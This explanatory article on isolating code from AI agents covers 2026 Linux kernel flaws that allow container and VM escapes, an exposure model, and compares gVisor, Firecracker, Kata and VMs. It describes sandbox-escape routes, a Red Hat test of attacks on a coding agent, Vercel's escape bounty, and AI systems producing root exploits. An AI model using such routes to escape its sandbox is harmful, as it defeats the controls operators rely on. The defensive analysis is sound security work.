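Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) came to light at the end of April. It let an ordinary user become root and had been in most versions of Linux since 2017, according to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026). The university urged administrators to patch container hosts and other shared machines as soon as possible. Kudelski Security's *Linux CVE-2026-31431 "Copy Fail" LPE Enables Stealthy Root Access, Container Escape* (2026) gives the flaw a severity rating of 7.8 out of 10. The score is lower because an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, but an agent's sandbox gives that ability to whoever influences the agent.

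A Red Hat employee tried the flaw from inside a container on OpenShift, the company's container platform. Red Hat (2026) reported that the flaw was exploitable and that the default controls probably weren't stopping it. Attackers were already using it. CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 1 May and gave federal agencies until 15 May to fix it, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-31431*.

Some fixes took longer. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026052752* (2026) lists a fix for Copy Fail in a 27 May update to the Ubuntu kernel for Microsoft's cloud. If that was the first fix for that kernel, its users waited about four weeks.

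Sources disagree about how much AI contributed to the discovery. The University of Toronto says Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found the flaw with the help of AI analysis. Bugcrowd, another security firm, says Theori's AI system found it in about an hour from a single prompt. Techzine's *It's raining Linux vulnerabilities* credits AI with finding only one of that spring's flaws, the later Fragnesia. That seems to be wrong, given the university's more detailed account.

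Copy Fail also led researchers to related flaws. The next was Dirty Frag, which attackers also exploited. Fragnesia appeared when organisations had only just dealt with Dirty Frag. According to Techzine, Dirty Frag's discoverer had to publish early because someone else had worked out the flaw from the kernel developers' quiet fix. A fix to open-source code is public as soon as the developers release it, so attackers can start work before most users have an update to install.

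GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) was older still, at about 15 years. Its discoverers, Nebula Security, say that it lets code escape from a container to the host, and the Linux distributor AlmaLinux says this needs no special capabilities. Linuxiac's *15-Year-Old Linux Kernel GhostLock Flaw Lets Local Users Gain Root* reported that Debian had released fixes for its supported kernels, Ubuntu had fixed its newest long-term version but not several older ones, and Amazon Linux's fix was still pending. At that point, even a diligent administrator on Amazon Linux would have had no fix to install.

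CVE-2026-72018 is a much weaker case against containers. It is also rated 7.8, but the attacker needs the capability to administer the whole machine's network, which a container shouldn't have unless somebody grants it. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports that XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, used an AI system to find the flaw in networking code that few people had examined, and that kernel developers fixed it in July.

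Red Hat's *Bug 2516386 (CVE-2026-72018)* (2026) rates the flaw only "medium", and the entry was still marked as new on 17 August. Debian's *CVE-2026-72018* shows that Debian 11 and 12 never contained the faulty code, and that Debian 13 has a fix in its security updates but not in its base kernel.

### What the figure of 5,976 counts

Cybernews also quotes Depthfirst, another company that sells AI-based security, as saying that 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities have been published since the start of the year. Depthfirst concludes that containers are no longer a security boundary. If even a tenth of those flaws let code escape a container, nobody could sensibly use containers to confine hostile code.

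Most kernel CVEs almost certainly don't let code escape a container. The kernel project assigns its own CVE numbers, as the entry "Assigner: Linux" in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-74513* (2026) shows, and it gives them to many ordinary bug fixes. OSV's *CVE-2026-72418* (2026) describes an error that made the kernel drop valid network connections, but still lists it with a severity of 7.5. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-46279* describes an unwanted warning from a memory-tracking feature.

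CVE numbers also come out in batches. On 15 August, the record for XBOW's flaw appeared at 05:51 (OSV, *CVE-2026-72018*, 2026). A record numbered 473 higher appeared less than six minutes later (OSV, *CVE-2026-72491*, 2026).

A Debian update from May fixed 399 kernel flaws, of which Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260513116* (2026) rates 1% as high, 14% as medium and 85% as low. If the same proportions held for all 5,976 flaws, about 60 would be high, and only some of those would be exploitable from inside a container. This is a rough estimate based on one company's ratings, and low ratings can be wrong. XBOW says human reviewers thought its flaw was too weak to matter.

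The total is therefore a poor measure of danger, but better evidence suggests that the danger is growing. Willy Tarreau, a kernel maintainer, says that reports to the kernel's security list have risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day, and that most are now correct (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic says that Mythos Preview, without human help, has produced working attacks that gain root on Linux. More reports should eventually leave fewer flaws in the kernel, but in the meantime there are more fixes for administrators to install and for attackers to study.

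### How much of the year is a host exposed?

A simple calculation shows why the number of flaws and the speed of patching both matter. A flaw is "usable" here if code in the container could exploit it to take over the host. Suppose k usable flaws become public each year, at random and independent times, and each stays unpatched on the host for d days.

On average, kd/365 flaws will appear in any period of d days. If they arrive at random, the probability that none appears in that period is exp(−kd/365). The host is safe from public flaws today only if none appeared in the last d days, so the share of time for which it is exposed is:

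1 − exp(−kd/365)

With six usable flaws a year and 14 days to patch each one, kd/365 is 84/365, or 0.23, and the host is exposed about 21% of the time, or 75 days a year. This is less than the full 84 days because some of the 14-day periods overlap.

| Usable flaws a year | Patched in 2 days | Patched in 14 days | Patched in 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 7% | 14% |
| 6 | 3% | 21% | 37% |
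| 12 | 6% | 37% | 60% |

These numbers are illustrations. Fourteen days is the deadline CISA set for Copy Fail, and 28 is about how long the Ubuntu cloud kernel may have taken. Six is a guess, but a plausible one, because researchers have described at least four flaws in 2026 that let code escape a container: Copy Fail, GhostLock, an error in the kernel's network filtering (CVE-2026-23111) and CVE-2026-80521. Depthfirst disclosed the last of these in August, and it was still unpatched in Ubuntu 26.04 when the company issued its warning.

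The formula still holds if some patches take longer than others, as long as d is the average. The assumption that flaws arrive independently is more doubtful, because Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia came in a cluster. When flaws cluster, their exposure periods overlap more, so the host is exposed for less of the year, unless the rush also slows patching. The formula also counts every usable flaw against every host, although a strict system-call filter or a missing kernel module would rule some of them out.

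A much bigger omission is unannounced flaws, since the 21% applies only to attackers who wait for a flaw to become public. GhostLock was in the kernel for about 15 years and Copy Fail for about nine. Anyone who knew about GhostLock before it was announced could have used it against affected hosts, however quickly their owners installed patches. If exposure were counted from the day each flaw entered the kernel, the share of time exposed would be close to 100%.

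Exposure leads to a break-in only if somebody gets hostile code into the container during those 75 days. This may never happen on a server that runs only its owner's programs, but an agent that reads web pages and installs packages gives an attacker many more chances.

### When a container is enough

Many engineers would reasonably argue that a well-configured, promptly patched container is good enough for code that a person has reviewed, or for a host with little worth stealing.

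Careful configuration would have closed the easiest escapes in SandboxEscapeBench, and it blocks XBOW's flaw. Fast patching cuts the exposed time in the example from 21% to 3%. It can also fix a flaw well before a working attack is published. Kernel developers fixed CVE-2026-23111 on 5 February, and Exodus Intelligence published the full details of a working attack on 8 June, according to Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota*. An administrator who installed the fix within a month of its release had it in place at least three months before those details came out.

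Kernel flaws may not be the most common way to escape a container. The software vendor NanoVMs reviewed a year of container escapes, and the review's author saw none that came from the kernel. The most common cause was mishandled symbolic links (files that point to other files), followed by code and command injection. This is one company's count, and the 2026 flaws make it look dated, but it is a good reason to keep the container software patched as well as the kernel.

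Review helps because a kernel exploit needs hostile code, which a reviewer might notice. But agents mostly run their code before anyone can read it, and a reviewer who approves a twenty-line script rarely reads the libraries it installs. Review is a convincing safeguard for code that has been through it and uses known versions of known libraries, but less so for a script an agent just wrote.

How quickly a host is patched also depends on the distributor, because the host's owner can install a fix the day it is released but no sooner. If untrusted code shares the host with other customers' work and the fix takes several weeks to arrive, the owner can do little except stop the code or move it.

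The argument about low-value hosts is sound, and Bugcrowd used the same logic in its advice on Copy Fail. It put shared services that run AI-generated code in the most urgent group and let machines dedicated to one tenant wait for the normal patching schedule, because a break-in on such a machine would affect only that tenant.

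## Which technologies give code its own kernel, and what do they cost?

An organisation that doesn't want to depend on how quickly its host kernel gets fixed can put a second kernel between the code and the host. The designs that do this differ in what an attacker can still reach after taking over the second kernel, and in how much memory and time they need.

These technologies can be compared by how they handle two requests from the analyst's chart script, first to open the spreadsheet and then to fetch exchange rates from a web service. In a container, the host kernel handles both with its own file-system and network code.

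### gVisor

The Sentry, gVisor's user-space kernel, is an ordinary host process written in Go. It reimplements about 200 Linux system calls, by shayon.dev's count, and never forwards the script's calls to the host. For example, when the script makes a system call to get its process number, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table, and according to the gVisor project, the host kernel receives no call.

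Opening the spreadsheet does involve the host. The Sentry can't normally open host files, so it sends the request to a companion process called the Gofer, which has slightly more privileges. The Gofer opens the file and passes back a descriptor, a handle for that one file. The Sentry then reads the spreadsheet with its own host system call and passes the contents to the script. gVisor's *Security Model* describes an exception called directfs, an option that lets the sandbox open files itself. With this option on, an attacker who took over the Sentry could attack more of the host's file-system code.

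For the exchange rates, the Sentry's own network code builds the packets and writes them to a virtual network card, and the host kernel carries them from there. gVisor (2020) acknowledged that adding networking could significantly weaken the security model. A host-networking mode skips the Sentry's network code and creates connections through the host kernel, which gives up some of the protection.

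Isolation therefore depends first on the Sentry. If the script exploits a flaw there, isolation depends on the Gofer and on how well the host kernel handles the 70 or so system calls the Sentry can make. The Sentry and the host kernel share no code, so an attacker would probably need two separate flaws.

Separate gVisor sandboxes can still share data. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), a study of leaks between containers and between VMs, points out that gVisor doesn't necessarily make private copies of files stored on the host, so two sandboxes that read the same file may both be using the host kernel's single copy in memory.

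### Firecracker

Amazon Web Services built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for customers. Lambda originally gave each customer a VM and used containers to separate that customer's programs from one another. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the design that replaced this one, which puts each program in its own microVM and runs many customers' microVMs on one machine.

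KVM, a part of the host's Linux kernel, manages the processor mode that prevents each guest from accessing the host's memory. A host process called the virtual machine monitor starts the VM and simulates its disk, network card and other devices. Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor that runs as a separate process for each microVM.

When the script opens the spreadsheet, the guest kernel looks for it on the simulated disk. If the guest already has the contents in memory, the request never leaves the VM. Otherwise, the guest kernel requests a numbered block of data from the disk. The processor pauses the guest, KVM passes control to Firecracker, and Firecracker reads the block from a disk image stored on the host.

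Firecracker gives the script a simulated disk, so the host never has to interpret a file name or folder that the script supplied. Agache and colleagues chose this design for security, because file systems are large and complex. The simulated disk is about 1,400 lines of code.

The web request takes a similar route. The guest kernel builds the packets and gives them to the simulated network card, Firecracker writes them to a virtual interface on the host, and the host kernel sends them on. This last step is much the same in gVisor, so a flaw in how the host kernel handles packets from a virtual interface could affect both.

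Isolation with Firecracker depends on the processor, KVM and Firecracker itself. KVM had about 120,000 lines of code in 2020. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines, written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. QEMU, an older and more general virtual machine monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines.

A wrapper called the jailer further confines the Firecracker process. Before the guest starts, it locks the process into its own directory, removes its privileges, and limits it to 24 system calls and 30 device-control requests. An attacker who takes over Firecracker is therefore still confined, much as in a very strict container. A flaw in KVM could be worse, because KVM runs inside the host kernel and the jailer doesn't confine it.

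### Kata Containers, full VMs and separate machines

Kata Containers, an open-source project started in 2017, runs each Kubernetes pod (a group of containers deployed together) inside a lightweight VM. Developers can keep using their existing container images and tools. Kata relies on a separate virtual machine monitor, often QEMU, so the amount of trusted code depends on which monitor the operator chooses.

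Kata can also handle files differently from Firecracker. In a set-up that Red Hat tested in July 2026, the container's files stay on the host and reach the guest through a shared-folder system called virtiofs. Software on the host looks up the spreadsheet for the guest, which means that software must be correct too. The web request leaves through a simulated network card and continues over the cluster's ordinary network.

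Red Hat's test compared three copies of the same coding agent. One ran in a Kata VM, one ran in NVIDIA's OpenShell on the shared kernel, and one ran in OpenShell inside a Kata VM. Red Hat tried two attacks on each:

| Attack | Kata alone | OpenShell alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the agent's environment variables to an outside program | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Alter a file in another container through Copy Fail | Failed | Succeeded | Failed |

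The results support using both, but they are weaker evidence about VMs than they seem. Copy Fail didn't work even inside the Kata guest, because of the way virtiofs supplies files. The attack never reached the boundary between guest and host, so the test didn't show whether that boundary would hold. Red Hat also ran the attacks directly instead of persuading the model to run them, which is a fair way to test the sandboxes. The article reports only which attacks succeeded and gives no figures for speed or memory overhead, despite the "benchmark data" promised in its title.

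A VM protects the host from the code inside it, but not the other way around. Zvonko Kaiser, an NVIDIA engineer who works on Kata, told a panel reported by Superuser in April 2026 that the infrastructure's owner can still read a Kata sandbox's memory. Preventing that requires confidential computing, which encrypts a VM's memory while it runs.

A full VM handles the two requests much as Firecracker does, but with a far larger monitor. QEMU supports more than 40 simulated devices, including video and USB, and can need up to 270 system calls. In return, it runs almost anything, while Firecracker can't start Windows without significant changes.

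Code on a separate physical machine reads files from that machine's own disk and sends web requests through its own network card. There is no shared kernel or hypervisor to attack. An attacker who controls the machine can reach other systems only over the network, so isolation depends on the network equipment and on every service that accepts connections from that machine. This approach requires a whole computer, and someone must wipe it before another customer's code runs on it.

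### WebAssembly and language isolates

WebAssembly code has no kernel of its own and can call only the functions that a host program, called a runtime, provides. To open the spreadsheet or make the web request, the script would call one of these functions, and the runtime would make the system call to the host kernel. Isolation depends on the runtime and on every function it provides. A flaw in the runtime could let an attacker take over an ordinary host process and make system calls directly to the host kernel.

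Isolates work on a similar principle. They let V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, keep several programs apart inside one process. Agache and colleagues warn that this involves trade-offs between compatibility and resistance to attacks such as Spectre, which infer secrets from the processor's behaviour. They rejected the approach for Lambda because customers may bring any Linux program, and a language engine can run only the forms of code it supports.

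WebAssembly might be enough for the chart script. shayon.dev originally described it as not yet viable for arbitrary code, then added an update in February 2026 after the programmer Simon Willison pointed to progress with Python. Pyodide, a version of Python for WebAssembly, now supports the common data libraries NumPy, pandas and SciPy. If the harness supplies the spreadsheet and exchange rates as input, the script can do its calculations without access to files or the network.

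A coding agent needs much more. It installs packages, runs compilers and starts programs that nobody chose in advance, and all of this software would need WebAssembly versions. The missing features are part of the protection for a narrow tool, but they soon restrict a general agent, and the operator may be tempted to add powerful functions that undo much of the benefit.

### Does gVisor satisfy the rule?

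Whether gVisor satisfies "not on the same kernel" depends on how strictly you read the rule. The weak reading requires only that a kernel other than the host's handle the code's own system calls. gVisor meets it because its Sentry handles those calls. The strict reading also requires the processor to isolate the code's kernel from the host. gVisor fails it because the Sentry is a process on the host kernel, with permission to make host system calls.

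Abhishek Bhardwaj, who works on OpenAI's infrastructure for running agents, argued for the strict reading of the rule against sharing a kernel. In his talk *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), he started with code running as a plain process and asked at each stage whether an attacker could still reach the host kernel. He gave the talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, and the technology news site The Stack dates it to 1 July 2026.

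Containers fail this test, and Bhardwaj thinks system-call filters don't solve the problem, because an operator can't predict which calls an agent's tools will need. With gVisor, an attacker needs two exploits in sequence, one for the Sentry or Gofer and another for the host kernel. He considers this harder but still possible, and expects newer models to get better at combining flaws. If an attacker takes over the guest kernel in a microVM, the host is still protected. Bhardwaj acknowledges that people have escaped from VMs before, and he expects more escapes as models improve.

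He also argued from experience that teams try containers, gVisor and V8, find that their agents need a complete Linux machine, and end up with VMs. He accepted that microVMs are slower, but advised new companies to use them from the start because "system tricks can cover performance issues, but they cannot hide security breaches".

Bhardwaj gave no measurements of how hard either boundary is to break. He is well informed but perhaps not neutral, because he was on the Google team that wrote crosvm, the monitor that Firecracker grew from, and later developed an open-source agent sandbox called Arrakis.

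Anthropic is the clearest counterexample among AI companies because it rates gVisor and VMs equally and uses gVisor in its chat product. Google Cloud also builds its Agent Sandbox on gVisor, with Kata as an alternative, though Google itself developed gVisor.

The gVisor project's introduction calls VMs "the gold standard of workload isolation", but its *Security Model* argues that virtualisation hardware alone doesn't make a system safe, because a VM also exposes host code, some of it more complex than a simple system call. It adds that the monitor often runs without a sandbox of its own. This is a good point about many VMs, but a weaker one about Firecracker, whose jailer sandboxes the monitor.

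gVisor and Firecracker both rely on the host's Linux kernel, which Firecracker uses for KVM, scheduling, memory and networking. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) ranks gVisor below full virtualisation because it relies on the host's operating system, but that reason doesn't distinguish the two very well. An attacker who has taken over either Firecracker or gVisor's Sentry is in a restricted process on the same kind of kernel. The attacker can use about 70 host system calls from the Sentry, compared with 24 system calls and 30 device-control requests from Firecracker.

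Bhardwaj's point about the guest kernel is stronger. The Sentry contains a file system, a network stack and memory management, and a serious flaw in any of them can put the attacker in a host process. In a microVM, the guest kernel does the same complicated work, and a flaw there gives the attacker control of only the VM. To reach the host, the attacker still has to break KVM or the monitor, which expose far fewer functions to the guest.

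Compromising gVisor's Sentry is probably harder than compromising a Linux guest kernel, because the Sentry is written in a memory-safe language and the kernel is mostly C. The microVM still seems the stronger boundary because it can contain an attacker who has fully compromised the guest kernel. How much stronger is unclear, and a carelessly configured QEMU could easily be weaker than gVisor.

An organisation that prefers gVisor can avoid much of the argument by running it inside a VM that holds nothing valuable. The Sentry then runs on the VM's kernel, which production systems don't share. The project considers gVisor's default way of intercepting system calls well suited to this because it needs no virtualisation hardware. If several customers share the VM, they still depend on gVisor to keep them apart, so the same argument applies to the tenant version of the rule.

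### Start-up, memory and disk speed

Agache and colleagues reported in 2020 that a Firecracker microVM with a minimal guest kernel reaches the application's code in under 125 milliseconds, and that one host can create up to 150 microVMs a second. VMs typically took seconds to start. At 125 milliseconds, starting a microVM would still take two and a half times as long as the 50-millisecond Python call that Wang and Zheng use as an example.

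Amazon found a 125-millisecond startup too slow when a customer was waiting, so Lambda keeps a few microVMs running in reserve. Platforms can also save a running VM with its software already installed and restore copies in milliseconds, according to shayon.dev. gVisor has no guest kernel to boot. The project's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* claims that sandboxes start "in milliseconds" but doesn't name a workload.

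For many agents, these delays hardly matter because the model is much slower. *Caging the Agents* (March 2026), which describes healthcare agents running under gVisor, reported that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply. A 125-millisecond start would add 4% to 25% to that wait.

Disk access has a higher overhead. The healthcare team measured roughly 20–40% overhead on sequential file reads under gVisor, and considered it harmless because their agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. It may not be harmless for a coding agent that compiles a large project, since the model can't continue until the build finishes. Wang and Zheng single out build tools as a poor fit for gVisor. *Firecracker* (2020) also names disk performance as the weakness of its microVMs at the time.

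How a VM accesses its files also affects its speed. Bhardwaj says that with a shared folder, the guest has to stop and call on the host for every file operation. With a simulated disk, the guest can keep data in its own memory and call on the host less often. Firecracker's use of a simulated disk, chosen for security, therefore also helps performance.

*Firecracker* reports that its monitor added about 3 MB of memory per VM, compared with 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor, which has more features, and 131 MB for QEMU. Browserbase's *what is firecracker* explains that such figures exclude the guest's own memory use. Each microVM keeps its own guest kernel in memory, and the guests may hold duplicate copies of the same files.

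VMs are also slow to return memory to the host. When a process in a container frees memory, the host can quickly use it elsewhere. A guest kernel tends to keep freed memory, and the host has to reclaim it through a driver called a balloon. gVisor avoids this because the Sentry takes memory from the host and returns it as the code uses more or less.

Holding on to memory can keep performance steady when programs compete for it. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one memory-heavy program for 80 minutes on each system while adding up to seven competing programs. The program's performance fell on the plain host, in ordinary containers and in gVisor, where it was also lower to begin with. It didn't fall in Firecracker, because each microVM had already obtained its memory and rarely needed more from the host. Operators may therefore have to choose between steady performance and fitting more sandboxes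 on a machine. Researchers are still trying to get both, and *ParaCell* (2026) proposes a design in which the guest kernel sends the host information about its planned memory use.

### Compatibility and graphics processors

A microVM runs a real Linux kernel, so most Linux software works in it unchanged. gVisor offers only the kernel features its developers have reimplemented. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* lists missing system calls as one of gVisor's main drawbacks.

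Popular agent software works in gVisor. Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents (OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent) in separate gVisor sandboxes, together with a chat server and Ollama, a program that runs models locally, in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*. This is the gVisor team's own demonstration, and it doesn't show that every tool an agent might install will work.

gVisor is easier to deploy in another way. Firecracker needs access to the processor's virtualisation features, which a rented cloud VM may not offer. Amazon runs Lambda's microVMs directly on physical servers. A company that rents ordinary VMs may therefore find gVisor much the simpler choice, whatever it thinks of Bhardwaj's argument.

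Agents that do machine-learning research also need graphics processors (GPUs). Firecracker leaves out GPU support to keep its code small, but Cloud Hypervisor and QEMU can give a VM direct access to a physical GPU. Bhardwaj said in a talk that only one sandbox at a time can use a GPU this way. The edited version of the talk adds that some GPUs can be divided between VMs if the hardware and driver support it.

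gVisor can give sandboxes a GPU by relaying their requests to the driver in the host kernel, and the project claims near-native speed. This makes the GPU driver part of the trusted code. It also sits awkwardly with *Security Model*, which says gVisor doesn't pass specialised device interfaces through to the host. An organisation should probably judge gVisor with a GPU separately from gVisor without one.

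### What would 1,000 sessions cost?

Suppose 1,000 agent sessions run at once and containers add no overhead. Each session's memory use peaks at 1,000 MB but averages 400 MB, because agents spend much of their time waiting for the model.

For a microVM, let *a* be the average memory in use, *p* the peak, *g* the guest kernel's share, *m* the monitor's share, and *r* the fraction of unused memory that the guest returns to the host. The memory per session is then:

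a + (1 − r)(p − a) + g + m

The value of *m* is 5 MB for Firecracker, which is Agache and colleagues' upper limit, and 131 MB for QEMU, which is the published figure. The 50 MB for *g* and the 50 MB of overhead for each gVisor sandbox are assumptions.

To convert memory use into cost, the example uses another figure from Agache and colleagues, who say memory accounts for roughly 40% of the capital cost of a typical server. The example assumes that this share holds for the container version and that the other designs differ only in how much memory they need.

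| Design | Memory for 1,000 sessions | Extra hardware cost over containers |
|---|---|---|
| Containers | 400 GB | 0% |
| gVisor | 450 GB | 5% |
| Firecracker, half of unused memory returned | 755 GB | 36% |
| Firecracker, no unused memory returned | 1,055 GB | 66% |
| QEMU, no unused memory returned | 1,181 GB | 78% |

If Firecracker's guests returned all their unused memory, the total would be 455 GB, almost the same as gVisor's. The total memory use of microVMs therefore depends far more on how much memory the sessions leave unused, and how much of it the host can recover, than on the monitor's 5 MB. The number of VMs isn't itself an obstacle. LWN, a Linux news site, described a demonstration with 4,000 microVMs on one Amazon server.

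The gVisor project claims that reclaiming idle memory lets operators fit "orders of magnitude more sandboxes" on each machine. In this example, gVisor fits about 2.3 times as many as Firecracker does when Firecracker returns no memory. Even if the average session used almost no memory, the ratio would be about 21 (1,055 MB against 50 MB). A smaller gVisor overhead would raise that limit, but the claim seems to hold only if sessions are idle nearly all the time.

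The container and gVisor totals also need spare memory for times when many sessions are busy at once. If the sessions are independent and each one's memory use has a standard deviation of 300 MB, the total for 1,000 sessions has a standard deviation of 300 × √1,000 MB, or about 9.5 GB, which is small. But Agache and colleagues warn that workloads from one application tend to rise and fall together. A thousand agents working on the same kind of task may well do so, and the operator would then need much more spare memory.

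Starting the microVMs takes few resources by comparison. If each session runs a command every ten seconds and every command gets a new microVM, the host must start 100 a second, which is within the limit Amazon reported for one host. Lambda sizes its reserve by multiplying the rate of starts by the time each takes, so it would need 100 × 0.125 seconds, or about 13 microVMs. But if each start fully occupies one processor core, starting VMs would keep 12 or 13 cores busy. Keeping one microVM for a whole session would avoid most of that work.

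The example leaves out processor speed, staff time and defences against attacks like Spectre. Amazon defends its Firecracker servers partly by turning off hyperthreading (running two threads on each core). gVisor needs such defences too, because its sandboxes also share the processor.

An operator can also reduce overhead by isolating only the work that needs it. Janet Kuo, a Kubernetes maintainer at Google, said on a panel reported by Superuser that ordinary containers may be fine for agents that only summarise text, while agents that run generated code or shell commands need strict sandboxing. The harness that calls the model can often stay in a container, so only the code it runs needs a microVM.

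### The options compared

The table assumes that each sandbox holds one customer's code and no credentials, and that valuable systems run elsewhere on the same host or, for the separate machine, on other machines. The weak and strict readings come from the dispute over gVisor, and the hardware version of the rule forbids sharing a physical machine.

| Option | Kernel that handles the code's system calls | Code that must be correct | Main cost | Readings of the rule it meets |
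|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Host kernel | Host kernel and container runtime | Lowest overhead | None |
| WebAssembly or isolate | None, as the code makes no system calls | Language runtime and the functions it provides | Limited choice of software | Arguably the weak reading |
| gVisor | The Sentry, a process on the host | Sentry, and after a flaw there, the Gofer and the host calls it can reach | Slower file access, some incompatible software | Weak |
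| Firecracker | Guest Linux kernel | Processor, KVM, Firecracker and its jailer | Unreturned memory, no GPU | Weak and strict |
| Kata Containers | Guest Linux kernel | Processor, KVM, chosen monitor and any file-sharing software | As for other VMs, with the amount depending on the monitor | Weak and strict |
| Full VM | Guest kernel of any kind | Processor, hypervisor and a large monitor | Most memory per VM, slow start | Weak and strict |
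| Separate machine | Its own kernel | Network equipment and any services it can reach | A whole computer | Weak, strict and hardware |

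## Can code still get out of a virtual machine?

Code can still get out of a virtual machine. In 2026, researchers broke the boundary around Linux virtual machines at least three times, each time through a flaw in the host's kernel. The guest kernel handles the code's system calls, but the guest still needs the host to run, and a flaw in any part of the host it relies on can let code out.

### What guest and host still share

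If the analyst's chart script takes over the guest kernel of its microVM, it can attack the hypervisor, the simulated devices, the host kernel code that serves those devices, and the processor.

In July 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), a flaw in KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 16 years, according to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, and could let a virtual machine take over its host on both Intel and AMD processors. Most standard deployments never run the faulty code, which is used for nested virtualization (running one VM inside another).

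Another KVM flaw, CVE-2026-99312, came to light in November. Exploiting it also requires nested virtualization, but it affects only AMD hosts. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* reports that researchers testing the flaw at the hosting company DigitalOcean read about 127 GB of the host's memory, and it traces the flaw to an incomplete fix from 2022. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* says the exposed memory includes other VMs' memory.

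The simulated devices can fail too. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a flaw in one of Firecracker's devices that might have let a guest's root user crash Firecracker, or possibly run code on the host.

The host kernel's networking code, which handles packets from the guest, can fail even if KVM and Firecracker are both sound. *Linux kernel* (Zhang, 2026) reported that a guest could crash the host through this code in some configurations. A crash doesn't reveal data, but it stops every VM on the machine.

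### An agent with root has already passed the guest kernel

Agents often get root inside their VMs so that they can install packages and change settings. On Linux, root can normally load new code into the kernel, so an agent with root effectively controls the guest kernel from the start, without exploiting a flaw. Patching the guest promptly doesn't prevent this, so the only boundary left is the one between guest and host.

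Withholding root makes an attack harder. An attacker needs root inside the VM to take over the host through Januscape, according to Security.NL's *Nieuw Linux-lek laat aanvaller uit guest VM ontsnappen en host overnemen*, and an attacker without root would first have to exploit another flaw, such as Dirty Frag. The Firecracker flaw also required root. An operator could install the usual packages in advance and run the agent under an ordinary account, although this won't suit every coding task.

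### PwnEscape

Vercel, a cloud company, sells a sandbox for code from AI agents and other untrusted sources. From 18 August to 1 September 2026, it offered up to $1 million in total to people who could break out of the sandbox or get round its network restrictions, according to ChannelNews' *Vercel met sa Sandbox pour agents IA à l'épreuve des hackers*. Each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM with a container inside. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* quotes Vercel as saying "the microVM, not the container, is the security boundary". Vercel's technology chief had already used an open-weight model to try to break out of the sandbox, and the model hadn't escaped.

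Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai then found the flaw now known as PwnEscape. According to iTnews, it was in the host kernel's code for handling network packets from guests, not in Firecracker or KVM. The kernel checked a packet and kept using the result after part of the packet had changed, so a guest could read host memory it should not have had access to.

Press reports agree on the identifier CVE-2026-99999. Vulners' *CVE-2026-99999* (2026) gives no technical details and is dated March 2026, months before the challenge, so the number may have begun as a placeholder.

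AWS listed kernel versions 4.4 to 6.18 as affected, but that range seems too narrow. Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that the kernel's developers traced the error to version 2.6.27, from 2008, and also put the fix into version 7.2.11. A kernel newer than 6.18 therefore isn't necessarily safe.

The Linux kernel's CVE team gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE gave it 8.8 because they assumed that an attacker needs some privileges inside the guest. An agent with root already has those privileges, so its operator has little reason to rely on the lower score.

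### What the researchers demonstrated

The first reports overstated the attack on Vercel. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* said the bounty notice covered an escape to the host and read and write access to other customers' data. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* later reported that the researchers leaked host memory on Vercel's production systems but took full control only of their own lab machines. Gerke puts the leak at about 32 bytes per packet.

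Even a leak could be serious in this design, because it could expose credentials. Vercel's firewall runs on the host and can add credentials to outgoing requests, so the host's memory may hold them. None of the reports says that any credentials leaked.

In the lab, Yibelo ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the jailer would have contained the attack. iTnews rightly points out that production systems aren't meant to run this way, and that the jailer limits what an attacker can do after taking over Firecracker. But the host kernel enforces those limits, and Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* quotes the researchers as saying that they also made small writes to the host kernel's memory. An attacker who could control such writes well enough might be able to remove the limits.

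AWS said its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services weren't affected and customers didn't need to do anything. The leak at Vercel is consistent with this, because Vercel rents whole physical servers from EC2 and runs its own microVMs on them, so it presumably has to maintain the host kernel itself.

### Patching a host full of VMs

Customers can't fix a flaw like PwnEscape from inside their VMs, so they depend on the host's operator to patch the host kernel and restart the machine. According to Clubic, the hosting company Netcup began restarting its servers, while Hetzner added a temporary filter.

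The kernel's developers accepted the fix on 8 October, but SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing their fixes at the end of the month. Adel Ka, a security specialist at Perplexity AI, claimed to have rediscovered the flaw with an AI assistant in under two hours, after seeing a screenshot of the bounty. Cybernews reports that the assistant needed only a one-word hint. The outlet had found no confirmed attacks outside research.

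A large provider can patch faster if it maintains its own kernels. OVHcloud's *Patch-Kampagne für CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape)* describes how the French hosting company patched tens of thousands of servers, with about a million VMs on them, in one week. Its engineers had crashed an unpatched host in about two minutes. They rejected live patching, which changes a kernel while it runs, because it would have required loosening some of the kernel's protections.

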